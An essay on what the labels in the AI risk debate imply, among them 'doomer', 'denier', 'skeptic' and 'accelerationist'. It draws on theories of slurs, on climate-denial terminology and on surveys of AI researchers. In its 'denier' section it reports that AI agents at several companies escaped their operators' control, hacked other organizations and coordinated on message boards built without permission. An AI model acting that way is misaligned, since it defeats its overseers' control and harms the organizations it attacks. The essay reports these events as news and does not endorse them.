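Whether "doomer" is an insult depends partly on whether a speaker can use the word and then cancel the insult. The philosopher Paul Grice pointed out that people can cancel what they suggest but not what they say. "Some of the guests left" suggests that others stayed, but a speaker can add "in fact, all of them did" without contradicting himself. If he says "all of the guests left", he contradicts himself by adding that some stayed.

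"Doomer" can usefully be compared with two other unflattering words, "quack" and "bean counter." A quack is someone who pretends to have medical skill, and "bean counter" is a disparaging term for an accountant.

- "She's a quack, and I mean no criticism" makes little sense, because being a quack is a fault.
- "She's a bean counter, and I mean no criticism" makes sense but is hard to believe, because the speaker could have said "accountant".
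- "She's a doomer, and I mean no criticism" makes sense and is easy to believe, at least from someone who works with doomers.

The disclaimer in the last sentence serves a purpose, though. "She puts extinction at 20%, and I mean no criticism" is odd because nobody would have suspected criticism. So "doomer" leads listeners to expect disapproval, but the speaker can withdraw that suggestion. The speaker can also withdraw the suggestion of bad reasoning. "She's a doomer, and nobody reasons more carefully" is surprising but consistent, whereas nobody could be gullible and also the most careful reasoner around.

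A disclaimer may fail even when it is consistent. *Enregisterment and AI-Conditioned Pejoratives* (Mütt, 2026), a thesis about insults that arise from conflicts over AI, discusses the speaker who says something offensive and then protests that it was just a joke. The speaker is trying to get the audience to reclassify the remark, and the audience can refuse by answering that jokes can hurt. "I mean no criticism" works the same way. The scientist may accept that the speaker is sincere and still wish the speaker had used another word.

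Another test is to negate the word or put it in a question, which removes some parts of its message and leaves others in place. "She isn't a quack" clears her of the charge and insults nobody. "She isn't a bean counter" means that she isn't an accountant, but it still expresses disdain for accountants, as does "Is she a bean counter?"

"Doomer" can be used like "bean counter" or like "quack". If someone says, "She isn't a doomer, she thinks we'll be fine", he denies that she holds the belief, but any contempt he has for people who do hold it still comes through, as it would with "bean counter". If he says, "She isn't a doomer. She thinks there's a 20% chance of extinction, but she has thought it through", he accepts that she holds the belief and denies that she has a fault, such as hysteria, as he would with "quack".

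Another possible explanation for that second example is that the speaker is using "not" to reject a word rather than a claim, as in "I'm not stubborn, I'm determined." But this explanation works less well for questions, and "Is she a doomer, or has she thought it through?" also sounds natural.

People seem to use "doomer" both as a name for a group and as a name for a bad way of thinking about AI. Amodei's "doomerism" is partly the second, which helps explain how he can mention a 25% chance of catastrophe and deny that he is a doomer. These are only judgments about a few invented sentences, and someone who learned the word in a Berkeley office might well judge them differently from someone who learned it on X.

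### Three theories of where the insult comes from

Philosophers have proposed several theories of how words insult, mostly to explain slurs. Mütt defines a slur as a socially prohibited word that expresses contempt for people because they belong to a recognized group. A pejorative is any word that conventionally expresses contempt or a negative evaluation, whether or not the speaker feels it. Editors put "doomer" in headlines, so it isn't socially prohibited and isn't a slur by Mütt's definition. The theories are still useful because they differ on how a word comes to insult.

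Christopher Hom argued in 2008 that the contempt a slur expresses is part of its meaning. On his theory, someone who uses a slur says, roughly, that a person deserves bad treatment for having bad traits, all because she belongs to a particular group. By analogy, a doomer would be someone who deserves to have her warnings ignored for being hysterical, all because she thinks AI might kill everyone. A listener who thinks nobody deserves this for holding that belief should conclude that there are no doomers.

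Hom's account works well for "She isn't a doomer, she has thought it through", but badly for the researchers in Berkeley. It implies that they insulted their colleagues at lunch every day without either side noticing. Hom could reply that insiders have given the word a second, harmless meaning, as he thinks happens when a group reclaims a slur. That may be so, but it doesn't explain how a listener can tell which meaning a speaker intends.

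Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore argued in 2013 that slurs offend because they are prohibited words, whatever they mean. This explains why some slurs offend even when a speaker is only quoting them. Of the theories, it is the least helpful for "doomer", which caused offense without being prohibited. Some people with high concern have asked others to stop using the word, which is the closest thing to a prohibition. A critic who keeps using it after hearing the request may cause a little extra offense, and Landau-Taylor's apology suggests that he felt this.

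Geoffrey Nunberg argued in 2018 that a slur differs from the neutral name for the same people because it belongs to a group that despises them. A speaker who chooses the slur over the neutral name aligns himself with that group. "Bean counter" fits this pattern, since people use it for accountants when no accountants are present.

Nunberg's theory best explains how insiders can use "doomer" neutrally while opponents use it to mock. On X, many of the people who say "doomer" are opponents, so a stranger who says it sounds like one of them. In an office where everyone says it, using it doesn't mark anyone as an opponent. The theory also explains why the disclaimer works, since the speaker is denying that he sides with the mockers. And it explains why the word can still convey disdain in a negated sentence, since the speaker has still chosen to use it.

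Without a neutral name, it is hard to tell whether a speaker means "doomer" as an insult. Where it is the only short name that people understand, using it is little evidence of which side he is on. If a neutral name did catch on, "doomer" would probably become more insulting, because the people who still used it would be doing so by choice. That isn't an argument against finding a neutral name, since readers could then tell more easily who meant to insult.

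The theory doesn't explain everything about the word either. Someone who had never heard "doomer" used would still guess that it wasn't a compliment, because it contains "doom". When people use it for a bad way of thinking, as Amodei does with "doomerism", the criticism seems to be part of the meaning, as Hom's theory says.

### Disliking doomers and doubting their reasoning

People can dislike doomers without thinking they reason badly. An investor might resent them for wanting to regulate his companies, but his resentment is no reason to doubt their forecasts.

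Some hostile uses of the word are moral accusations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, was among those who blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". The accusation is serious, and people who give warnings should care about how others may act on them, but a warning can be true even if it inspires a crime.

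A charge that someone reasons badly is different because, if it is correct, listeners should take that person's forecasts less seriously. Bristow and colleagues list examples aimed at researchers who worry about losing control of AI. Critics have called their concerns alarmism, a fixation, pseudo-religious and untethered from reality, and the researchers complain that they hear these charges instead of arguments. Most of these researchers are not fatalists, though they are often accused of fatalism.

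The religious comparison is the most common of these charges, and critics use it in very different ways. Thelot, in *The AI Apocalypse*, likens warnings about AI to older prophecies of the end of the world. He concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties". Landau-Taylor compares them to the prophecies of early Christians and Marxists. In each movement, he says, the leading thinkers carefully avoided giving a date, while their followers expected the great change in their own lifetimes. But he adds that such patterns do not bear directly on whether any particular prophecy is true.

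Landau-Taylor is right about this. If astronomers announced that an asteroid was on its way, their warning would sound much like the Book of Revelation, and the sensible response would be to check the orbit. The comparison does have a more modest use. People have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong, so a community's sincere belief in it is weak evidence. That is a reason to give less weight to how many people are worried and more to their arguments.

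*What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026), a newsletter published nine days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, describes a subculture that "fervently believes they are building a machine god, possibly a malevolent one". The newsletter puts "whistleblower" in quotation marks and tells anxious readers not to worry. It also quotes Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con*, which argues that doomers and boosters both believe that AI's development is inevitable and that the technology will be powerful, autonomous and ultimately beneficial "if we play our cards right".

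That claim is about what people believe, so anyone can check it. It is wrong about Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. It fits Amodei better, since he expects great benefits from AI and is building it. The phrase "machine god" is harder to check. It might mean only that these people expect AI to be far more capable than any human, which many of them do, but it also suggests that they believe this as a matter of faith. To support that, a critic would need to show how they respond to evidence, such as whether they lower their estimates when a prediction fails.

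### Could people with high concern reclaim the word?

Groups have often adopted names that their opponents gave them. In 1906 the *Daily Mail* mocked militant campaigners for women's votes as "suffragettes", and they liked the word enough to call their newspaper *The Suffragette*. The name also usefully distinguished them from the suffragists, who kept to legal methods. Nunberg's theory is that reclaiming a name works when so many members use it that hearing it no longer reminds people of the group's enemies.

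Some people with high concern about AI risk have begun to call themselves "doomers", often in reply to someone who used the word first or to save space in a post. Landau-Taylor says that they do so for lack of a better alternative, which sounds more like resignation than pride. The word also appears outside the AI debate in the name of a podcast, *Doomer Optimism*, which suggests that its doomers haven't given up. The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) lists an episode in which its researcher SJ Beard discussed disaster preparedness and community resilience.

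If people with high concern reclaimed "doomer", the word would be less hurtful but no clearer. Someone who proudly called themselves a doomer might have a p(doom) of 5% or 95%, and newcomers would still take "doom" to mean certainty. Amodei would presumably still refuse the name, so journalists would have to find out who had accepted it before using it. Reclaiming the word also wouldn't provide a fair name for people with low concern.

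Reclaiming "doomer" would probably also make the identity problem worse. If the scientist had spent years calling herself a doomer and made friends among other doomers, she might find it harder to lower her estimate to 2% than if only her opponents had used the word.

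## "Denier", and the search for a counterpart to "doomer"

Even if people with high concern accepted "doomer", the people who disagree with them would still need a name. In 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger with high concern who publishes weekly roundups of AI news, asked his readers to suggest one. He wanted something about as short and catchy as "doomer", with "exactly the same level of implied respect".

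"Doomer" implies little respect, so an exact counterpart would have to be a bit rude too. Most of the people who replied to the request for one suggested rude words.

### Foomers, Mary Sues and maniacs

One suggestion was "foomer", for people who want to speed AI up and trust that everything will work out. It rhymes with "doomer", but it fits a different group better. "Foom" is the imagined sound of a rapid take-off to superintelligence, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped make the word popular by arguing that this could happen, would count as a foomer himself. "Vroomer" avoids the confusion, but it sounds childish and leaves out people who don't think AI is advancing very fast.

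Someone else proposed "Mary Sue", on the grounds that people with low concern aren't thinking about a problem at all but indulging in wish fulfillment. In fan fiction, a Mary Sue is a character so gifted and lucky that nothing can go wrong for her. The name is an accusation about how people arrived at their view, and most of the public would need a footnote to understand it. (It also picks the wrong person, since the author does the wishing, not the character.)

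The person who proposed "AI maniac" argued that mania is the opposite of depression and that both involve false beliefs, rosy in mania and gloomy in depression. This treats the two sides alike, since it describes both as mentally ill. But the proposer added that letting AI systems loose in the economy is what a maniac would do, and most listeners would understand the word only in that sense. People in the same discussion also suggested "believers", "fanatics", "prophets" and "priests". These apply the religious comparison to the people who usually make it, but it is no better an argument against them.

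"Doer" came from the economist Tyler Cowen, who had used it in an email. It is short and inoffensive, and one person in the discussion seriously considered adopting it while admitting that it didn't match "doomer". But it flatters the people it describes by implying that the other side does nothing, although Yudkowsky has worked on the problem for more than 20 years. It also doesn't suit Emily Bender, because she wants the AI industry to do much less.

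### "Accelerationist"

"Accelerationist" has the advantage that some people chose it for themselves. In 2022 a few people on Twitter, including the physicist Guillaume Verdon, started a movement for developing AI and other technology as fast as possible. They named it "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, as a dig at effective altruism.

The name describes what someone wants to happen, but not how dangerous they think AI is. A person can think extinction very unlikely and still want AI to go slowly because of jobs, surveillance or electricity bills. Others see serious danger and still want to accelerate part of the technology. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has put his p(doom) at about 10%, and he calls his own position "d/acc", where the "d" stands mainly for defense. The early e/acc writings also disclaimed any special loyalty to biological life.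 Someone who took that literally could expect machines to replace humanity and be pleased about it.

Accelerationists and doomers also have more in common with each other than with someone who thinks chatbots are a fad. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* lists assumptions that opposed camps in Silicon Valley share, among them that human minds aren't unique and that the future will get very strange very quickly. Someone who rejects these assumptions will probably worry little about AI risk, but wouldn't think of themselves as an accelerationist.

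### What an AI risk denier would have to deny

"Denier" was the suggestion people took most seriously. The person who raised it had climate change in mind and wondered whether the word was too harsh. But they thought a neutral observer, told of a dispute between "doomers" and "deniers", wouldn't find "deniers" the harsher term. Another reader disagreed, because "denier" implies a level of evidence that people who are highly concerned about AI risk don't have.

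The best argument for "denier" starts from the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which the heads of the leading AI companies signed. It calls only for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. One defender of the word called it irrational, or at least uninformed, to disagree with the statement. A person with a p(doom) of 1% could easily sign, since a 1% chance of everyone dying is a dreadful risk. Someone who refuses because they think the danger is negligible has to be very sure of that, and the defender thought nobody had grounds for that certainty.

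Suppose a person starts with a 5% estimate of the chance of catastrophe from AI, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. To get down to 0.01%, she has to move the odds against catastrophe from 19:1 to 9,999:1. That takes evidence more than 500 times as likely to turn up if AI is safe as if it isn't, and it is hard to think of any that strong.

The case for "denier" is weakest in its starting estimate of the risk. Someone who reasons that humanity has survived every technology so far may start with a probability of AI catastrophe near 0.01%, which leaves those who worry about the risk to produce the evidence. The two sides disagree about who has the burden of proof, and anyone who says "denier" has assumed that it falls on those who doubt the risk.

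The word "denier" reached a large audience on September 14, 2026, six days after Jacob Coxon resigned, when The Nation published Futrelle (2026), *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. Futrelle described a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that AI agents had escaped their control and hacked other organizations. In the worst case, about 1,200 OpenAI agents had used message boards they had built without permission. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

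A person could certainly deny some of this. Anyone who says that AI agents don't escape their operators' control is now wrong about events that the operators have admitted. But Cotra's remark is a judgment, and Coxon's warning that AI could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade is a forecast. "AI risk" in the headline could mean any of these, so "AI risk denier" could mean someone who ignores the news or someone who has read all 91 pages of the investigation and still thinks extinction very unlikely. The second person isn't denying anything in it. (Editors usually write headlines, so the word may not have been Futrelle's choice.)

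On the same day The Intercept published Lennard (2026), *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. Lennard complains that the choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to overlook data centers and AI weapons. A reader who takes "AI risk" to mean extinction might well call her a denier, though her whole article is a warning about AI.

"Denier" is also the wrong word for people who have never seen the evidence, because it implies that they have refused it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic that week as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. Field found that even many AI experts, despite being highly skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, which may be a fault in an expert but is not the same as denial.

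### What AI researchers told Grace and colleagues

For "denier" to be fair, there should be an established finding to deny, and the obvious place to look for one is expert opinion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey with the 5% median. The researchers wrote to roughly 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part.

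Each participant saw one of three versions of the question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, which differed in the cause and the deadline.

| Cause and deadline | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

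People asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave a higher median than people asked about extinction from AI in general, which can't be right because the general risk includes the narrower one. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the figures are clearly rough.

The survey also asked participants to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, "e.g. human extinction". About 58% gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance, 38% gave it at least 10%, and one in ten gave it at least 25%. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance.

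Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among those who declined to take part in the survey. He told Scientific American that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea. Another concern is that only people worried about AI risk responded. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by Katja Grace, who led the survey, addresses this fairly well. The invitation didn't mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. People who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%.

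People who can barely remember thinking about the subject give the same median as everyone else, which raises some doubt about the questions themselves. The 5% may partly be a polite answer to a question about something that sounds unlikely but not impossible. Grace and colleagues mention a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on whether the question included examples of other rare events.

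Another large survey seems to contradict this one, but the two measured different things. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes "Our survey suggests not", based on over 4,000 researchers' replies to the open question "What worries you most about AI?" According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% of the researchers in that survey saw more benefits than risks in AI, and 9% saw more risks. A person can see more benefits than risks, worry most about fake videos, and still give extinction a 5% chance. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

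The one claim here that a person could deny is that many AI researchers take the possibility of extinction seriously. One reason Grace gives for listening to researchers' guesses is that people had often assumed nobody working in AI was worried. Anyone who still says that is wrong, and calling them a "denier" would be harsh but not absurd.

Participants disagreed about the danger itself, and Grace and colleagues concluded from the spread of answers that there is no strong evidence, "understood by all experts", that such an outcome is either certain or implausible. If a p(doom) under 5% made someone a denier, about 42% of the participants would be deniers. The survey asked 671 participants about other people's fears, and 55% of them attributed those fears largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

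Other groups of experts are even further apart. When the paper appeared in a journal in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared it with a 2022 study that asked about extinction from AI by 2100. The median estimate was 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters.

The researchers' forecasts have also proved inaccurate. In 2023 they expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's model solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, about three years later. That is a reason to distrust their numbers, but not a reassuring one, since they expected progress to be much slower than it was.

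### The same argument about the climate

People who write about climate change have argued about the word "denier" for about 20 years. In 2007 the columnist Ellen Goodman put global warming deniers on a par with Holocaust deniers, adding that one group denied the past and the other the present and future. Many of the people she meant took offense at the association with Holocaust denial and preferred "skeptic".

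In 2010 Saffron O'Neill and Maxwell Boykoff published a letter titled "Climate denier, skeptic, or contrarian?" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They objected to using the three words loosely for a very mixed group of people. Some doubt the temperature record, some accept it but dislike the proposed remedies, and others attack climate science for ideological reasons. O'Neill and Boykoff wanted to reserve "contrarian" for the last group, and they warned that careless labeling would polarize the debate further.

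*Correlates of climate change skepticism* raises a similar problem for researchers who measure these opinions. Some members of the public actively reject climate science, while others are unsure, and the unsure group is usually larger. A pejorative that covers both groups makes it hard to tell how many people reject the science.

Howarth and Sharman (2015), in *Why we need to lose labels in the climate debate*, went further and recommended dropping the labels. In their review of the research, they argued that labels on every side serve to isolate people and dismiss what they say, and that scholars who sort opinions into types neglect the reasons behind them. Their examples in The Conversation include politicians who attack "flat-earth climate sceptics", science writers who call their critics "alarmists", and a proposal to call anyone who says "denier" a "global warming Nazi". They thought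 that removing the labels could make the discussion more constructive, but they had only reviewed how people use labels and had not tested what happens when people stop.

In September 2015, the Associated Press (AP), whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow, told its reporters to avoid both "skeptics" and "deniers" and to write "climate change doubters" or "those who reject mainstream climate science" instead. Scientists who debunk claims about psychic powers and the like consider themselves the real skeptics, and they had complained that people who reject climate science had taken the word from them. These scientists preferred "deniers", but the people it described had said that it sounded like "Holocaust denier".

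"Doubters" was a weak compromise, because some of the people it described didn't sound doubtful. Senator James Inhofe, for example, called global warming a hoax in the title of a book. The longer phrase is much better, because it specifies what a person rejects and indicates that most scientists accept it.

The Guardian went the opposite way in 2019, telling its journalists to write "climate science denier" instead of "climate sceptic". *Counteracting climate denial*, a review of research on how to respond to it, also defends "denial", because calling it "scepticism" confuses pretended scientific caution with real caution. Whatever its tone, "climate science denier" specifies what the person denies.

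Climate deniers generally don't accept that name, though a reader who replied to Mowshowitz thought that they do, unlike people with low concern about AI. The physicist Richard Lindzen, however, said he preferred "denier" to "skeptic", because a skeptic concedes that there is a strong case to be doubtful about. Even "skeptic", the milder word, met resistance. *Embracing and resisting climate identities in the Australian press* describes a government minister in 2006 who called himself a "greenhouse sceptic" and a state party leader who rejected the same label.

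Researchers looking for a politer word than "denier" have tried "contrarian". *Addendum*, a note to a 2019 journal study of who appears in climate news, defines a contrarian as someone who opposes the majority position and describes the term as "not negatively charged". The study took some of the people it called contrarians from a website's "global warming denier database". The word wouldn't suit the AI debate, where a majority position is hard to identify.

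### How far the comparison with climate goes

The comparison holds best for claims about what AI can already do. *Foundations of climate change denial* lists what climate deniers reject, starting with the warming trend, followed by its human causes, its harmful effects and the policies meant to limit it. Someone who insists that AI systems have barely improved since 2023 is likewise rejecting a publicly recorded trend. Another resemblance is the attack on motives. Claims that climate scientists lack integrity became a major theme of climate denial, and David Sacks made a similar attack with the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex".

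The analogy with climate denial also extends to a subtler kind of denial. *Counteracting climate denial* distinguishes "literal" denial that the planet is warming from "implicatory" denial, in which people accept the facts but not what follows from them for their own conduct. Executives who give AI a 10–25% chance of causing catastrophe and keep building it look more like implicatory deniers than like people with low concern. They would answer that a more careful company is better than a less careful one. Either way, "denier" would cover some of the people whom others call doomers, which is awkward for people with high concern.

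The comparison fails because the main claims rest on different evidence. One of Mowshowitz's readers guessed that the case for climate change rests on trillions of data points and the case for AI risk on perhaps a hundred. The numbers are made up, but the difference is real, since thermometers have recorded the warming and nobody has observed a superintelligence. Goodman's deniers rejected claims about the present as well as the future, while a person can accept every known fact about today's AI and still think that extinction is very unlikely.

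*A Closer Look at Climate Change Skepticism* (Schmidt 2010) contrasted what bloggers, pundits and politicians said about the climate with what experts thought. In the AI debate, there are experts on both sides. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award for work that modern AI depends on. Hinton and Bengio now campaign about the danger, while LeCun, as Alexander notes, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. The AP's better phrase has no equivalent here because there is no mainstream science of AI extinction for LeCun to reject.

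### False balance

Some people will object that a neutral name is unfair when one side is wrong. If journalists give both camps equally polite names, readers may conclude that both have equally good arguments. Climate coverage shows that this can happen. Jules and Maxwell Boykoff found in 2004 that just over half of the articles they sampled from four leading American newspapers gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were warming the planet and the view that the warming was natural. The 2019 study of climate news found that 386 contrarians appeared in 49% more articles than 386 scientists.

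But both studies measured attention, and a reporter can give someone less attention without calling him anything rude. Maxwell Boykoff exposed false balance and, six years later, objected to the careless use of "denier", and he saw no conflict between the two. A neutral description such as "people who think the Earth is flat" does not win converts to the view it describes.

The objection is a little stronger for headlines, where a writer has room for a name but not for the evidence, and a polite name may make a bad argument seem somewhat more respectable. But in the AI dispute, each side thinks the other is simply wrong. If that were enough to justify a loaded name, it would justify both "doomer" and "denier", and readers would learn only which side the newspaper was on. A reporter who thinks LeCun is badly mistaken can say so, quote his estimate beside the researchers' median of 5%, and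 explain what is wrong with his reasons.

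## "Skeptic": doubt about what?

"Skeptic" is more polite than "denier", and many people with little concern about AI risk use it for themselves. It is also the usual word in the small academic literature about them. Its main drawback is that "AI skeptic" doesn't specify what the person doubts.

### "AI risk skeptic" as an academic term

Roman Yampolskiy has written about skepticism of AI risk since 2014. He isn't a disinterested observer, since his p(doom) is 99.9%. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), he acknowledges that as an AI safety researcher he would benefit from more interest in the field, and that "as a human being with a survival instinct" he would benefit from not being exterminated.

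He defines AI risk skeptics as people who dismiss or doubt the "scientific consensus of the AI Safety community" about superintelligent AI. They may doubt that the dangers will arise, that the effects would be severe, or that safety research is a practical use of resources. "AI risk deniers" also reject concern about systems already in use.

Yampolskiy has a good reason for using both "denial" and "skepticism". Anyone can examine the harm that existing systems do, so denying it means denying evidence. Nobody can test a superintelligence yet, so he thinks "skepticism" is a reasonable name for doubts about one. But he also defines denial as including "unwarranted doubt" that contradicts the consensus, and adds that many deniers call themselves skeptics. Whether someone is a skeptic or a denier then depends on whether her doubt is warranted, which is what the two sides disagree about.

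The consensus within AI safety is a problem too, because many people enter the field already worried. Their agreement that AI is dangerous is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among AI researchers in general would be, and those researchers' estimates vary enormously. Yampolskiy answers the objection that most AI researchers aren't worried by saying that facts don't depend on votes. He writes that 2 + 2 = 5 would still be wrong if every mathematician believed it. That is true, but it also means that someone can contradict the AI safety community and be right.

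His list of skeptics has six kinds of people:

- people with no training in AI safety, such as psychologists and web developers
- AI researchers who are experts in something else
- professional skeptics, such as Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society
- people who haven't read the literature
- people who have met only weak versions of the arguments
- people with a financial interest or a psychological bias

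There are surely people of all six kinds, but the list leaves out anyone who has studied the best arguments for AI risk and found them unconvincing. Yampolskiy thinks it is "difficult for a sharp mind" to do that, but the superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's study discussed the arguments with worried experts and still thought extinction very unlikely. Yampolskiy describes skeptics as smart and ethical, even though some of them had called researchers like him "AI weenies". But he treats their opinion as a mistake to explain, and follows the list with a section on "countermeasures".

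*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a later survey, starts with a kinder definition of skeptics as "measured and discerning" people who accept that AI poses some risks, doubt how large they are, and want more research. It calls people who dismiss the risks denialists. It then sorts skeptical arguments "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings that include "Crux of Time Illusion", "Large Assumptions of Faith" and "Clueless".

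The conclusion of the 2023 survey no longer separates skeptics from denialists. Yampolskiy wrote in 2021 that it was important to call out "AI risk denialism", and the survey has a very similar sentence about the need to "explicitly call out instances of AI risk skepticism". If skeptics are people who want more research, it is hard to see why anyone should call them out.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also quote an observation that makes agreement among well-read people harder to trust. People who find the introductory arguments for AI risk weak tend to stop reading, so most of those who know the advanced arguments were persuaded by the introductory ones. As a result, nearly everyone who knows the standard reply to a skeptic's objection will find that reply convincing, which could happen even if the reply is weak.

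### Doubting AI's power, doubting extinction and opposing the industry

Outside these papers, people use "AI skeptic" in at least three ways. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *AI skepticism* defines the stance as skepticism about arguments that advanced AI poses a catastrophic or existential risk. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) means something closer to doubt about the technology itself. Salvaggio, an artist who works with AI's glitches, calls the machine fragile and "hopelessly stupid". Others use the term for people who oppose the AI industry, whatever they think of its products.

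A person can be a skeptic in one of these senses and not in the others. Jensen Huang doubts that AI will end the world, but he sells chips to people who expect it to be very powerful. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to stop the leading AI companies because he expects their products to be powerful enough to kill everyone. A newspaper could justify calling either man an AI skeptic, although they agree on little except that AI will be powerful.

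Some writers try to reduce the confusion by dividing the debate into more than two camps. *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* argues that it has three sides: boosters, doomers and realists. Boosters and doomers agree that AI is advancing extremely quickly, and both accuse the realists of harming society by refusing to see it. The three-way division is an improvement, but "realist" is a poor name for one side because everyone in the debate thinks their own view is realistic.

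### Emily Bender and Alex Hanna

Bender and Hanna are AI skeptics in all three senses. They consider even the term "AI" misleading. In a passage that Bender and colleagues quote, *The AI Con* calls doomers and boosters "two sides of the same coin" because both believe in AI's power. The book describes the evidence for the doomers' scenarios as thin or nonexistent.

If AI can't do most of what its makers say, there is little reason to expect it to bring either utopia or extinction. This argument depends on what AI can do, which changes every few months. *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review, complains that the book's picture of AI would have been accurate enough in 2020 but has not advanced since. The reviewer has a point, since a system that can solve the Navier–Stokes problem is not mere hype. That doesn't mean AI could exterminate anyone, but Bender and Hanna need another reason to think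 it couldn't.

Bender and Hanna worry a great deal about AI but little about existential risk. Their worries about present harms don't depend on AI being weak. In *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, they want research and policy to concentrate on "not using this technology to hurt people". Bender also supports artists who object to the theft of their work and workers who object to having technology imposed on them. If AI became good enough to replace illustrators, Bender and Hanna's argument against extinction risk would be weaker, but illustrators would have more reason to object.

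Louis Rosenberg, the head of an AI company, used a harsher label than "skeptic" in his essay "The rise of AI denialism", about people who he thought were refusing to accept that AI would soon be everywhere. Bender (2026) replied in *Resistance Isn't Denialism* that the word makes opponents of AI seem frightened or ill-informed, when in fact they are fighting it. People can oppose a plan without denying that it exists, as a union does when it fights the closure of a factory.

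"Skeptic" has a milder form of the same problem, because it makes opposition sound like disbelief. Bender does disbelieve many claims about AI, but she would rather talk about who profits from it and who gets hurt. According to the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, she and Hanna have proudly called themselves "AI hype busters". That name has the advantage of describing what they do, but it is accurate only if the claims they attack are hype.

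### Other critics who fear something else

Several writers made similar arguments in 2026, but not all of them said that extinction was unlikely. Lennard, for example, calls executives' talk of existential risk "highly convenient" because it came just as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing. A convenient warning can still be true, so readers can't tell from this how likely she thinks extinction is. She is a critic of the industry, but calling her an "AI risk skeptic" implies that she thinks the risk is low, and her argument doesn't depend on that.

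The science writer Philip Ball is more clearly a skeptic about extinction. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), he argues that the industry has used old stories about intelligent machines to set the terms of the debate, and that journalists wrongly assume the people who build AI must know best. He says the real counterargument is about the framing, not "the numbers or probabilities".

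Ball is right that building a technology doesn't make someone an expert on its effects on civilization. But even if a company frames a question to suit itself, the answer can still be yes. Geoffrey Hinton is also an awkward example for Ball, who reports that Hinton left Google to speak more freely about the dangers. Ball's explanation is that people in the industry now seem to believe their own myth. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't make the danger a myth.

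*AI Doomer Doublethink* (2026), by a software commentator who calls himself a skeptic, divides people in the debate into accelerationists, doomers, skeptics and "cheerleaders", who give doomers access to their large audiences. It describes skeptics as wanting society to deal first with harms such as faked sexual images, faulty facial recognition and chatbots that worsen mental illness. It also recommends a statement that lists engineered pandemics and mass unemployment among its risks, so the commentator's own worries extend beyond present harms.

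His most interesting argument is that fear of superintelligence helps the companies building it. If nobody can enforce a worldwide ban, and only a superintelligence can defend against another one, people who are frightened enough will want their own side to build one first. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want such a ban, would reject the first premise. The argument is about the consequences of believing in AI risk, so even if it is right, it doesn't bear on whether the belief is true.

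### Fizzlers, How-skeptics, Why-skeptics, Solvabilists and Anthropociders

*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* (2023), by a self-described non-expert, sorts reasons for low concern by where they depart from the usual argument for AI risk. This is more useful than sorting skeptics by their failings, because it suggests what evidence could change each person's mind.

**Fizzlers** think superintelligence isn't coming, or is too far off to worry about yet. Some say intelligence requires biology, or has a ceiling not far above the human level. Others expect progress to stall for lack of data or money, or point out that most predictions of huge change have been wrong. To change their minds, they would need to see AI do what they thought it couldn't, and keep improving. Since 2023, they have seen more evidence against their view than any other group has. A Fizzler who thinks only biological brains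 have "true" intelligence might dismiss any achievement, but could still learn that a machine doesn't need true intelligence to be dangerous.

The taxonomy's Fizzlers also include people who expect civilization to collapse before anyone builds a superintelligence. This group may be larger than it sounds. The taxonomy cites a British poll in which 61% of the people who put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% gave this expectation as a reason. "Skeptic" is an odd name for someone who isn't worried about AI because she expects a nuclear war first, and she should worry more about AI if the war comes to seem less likely.

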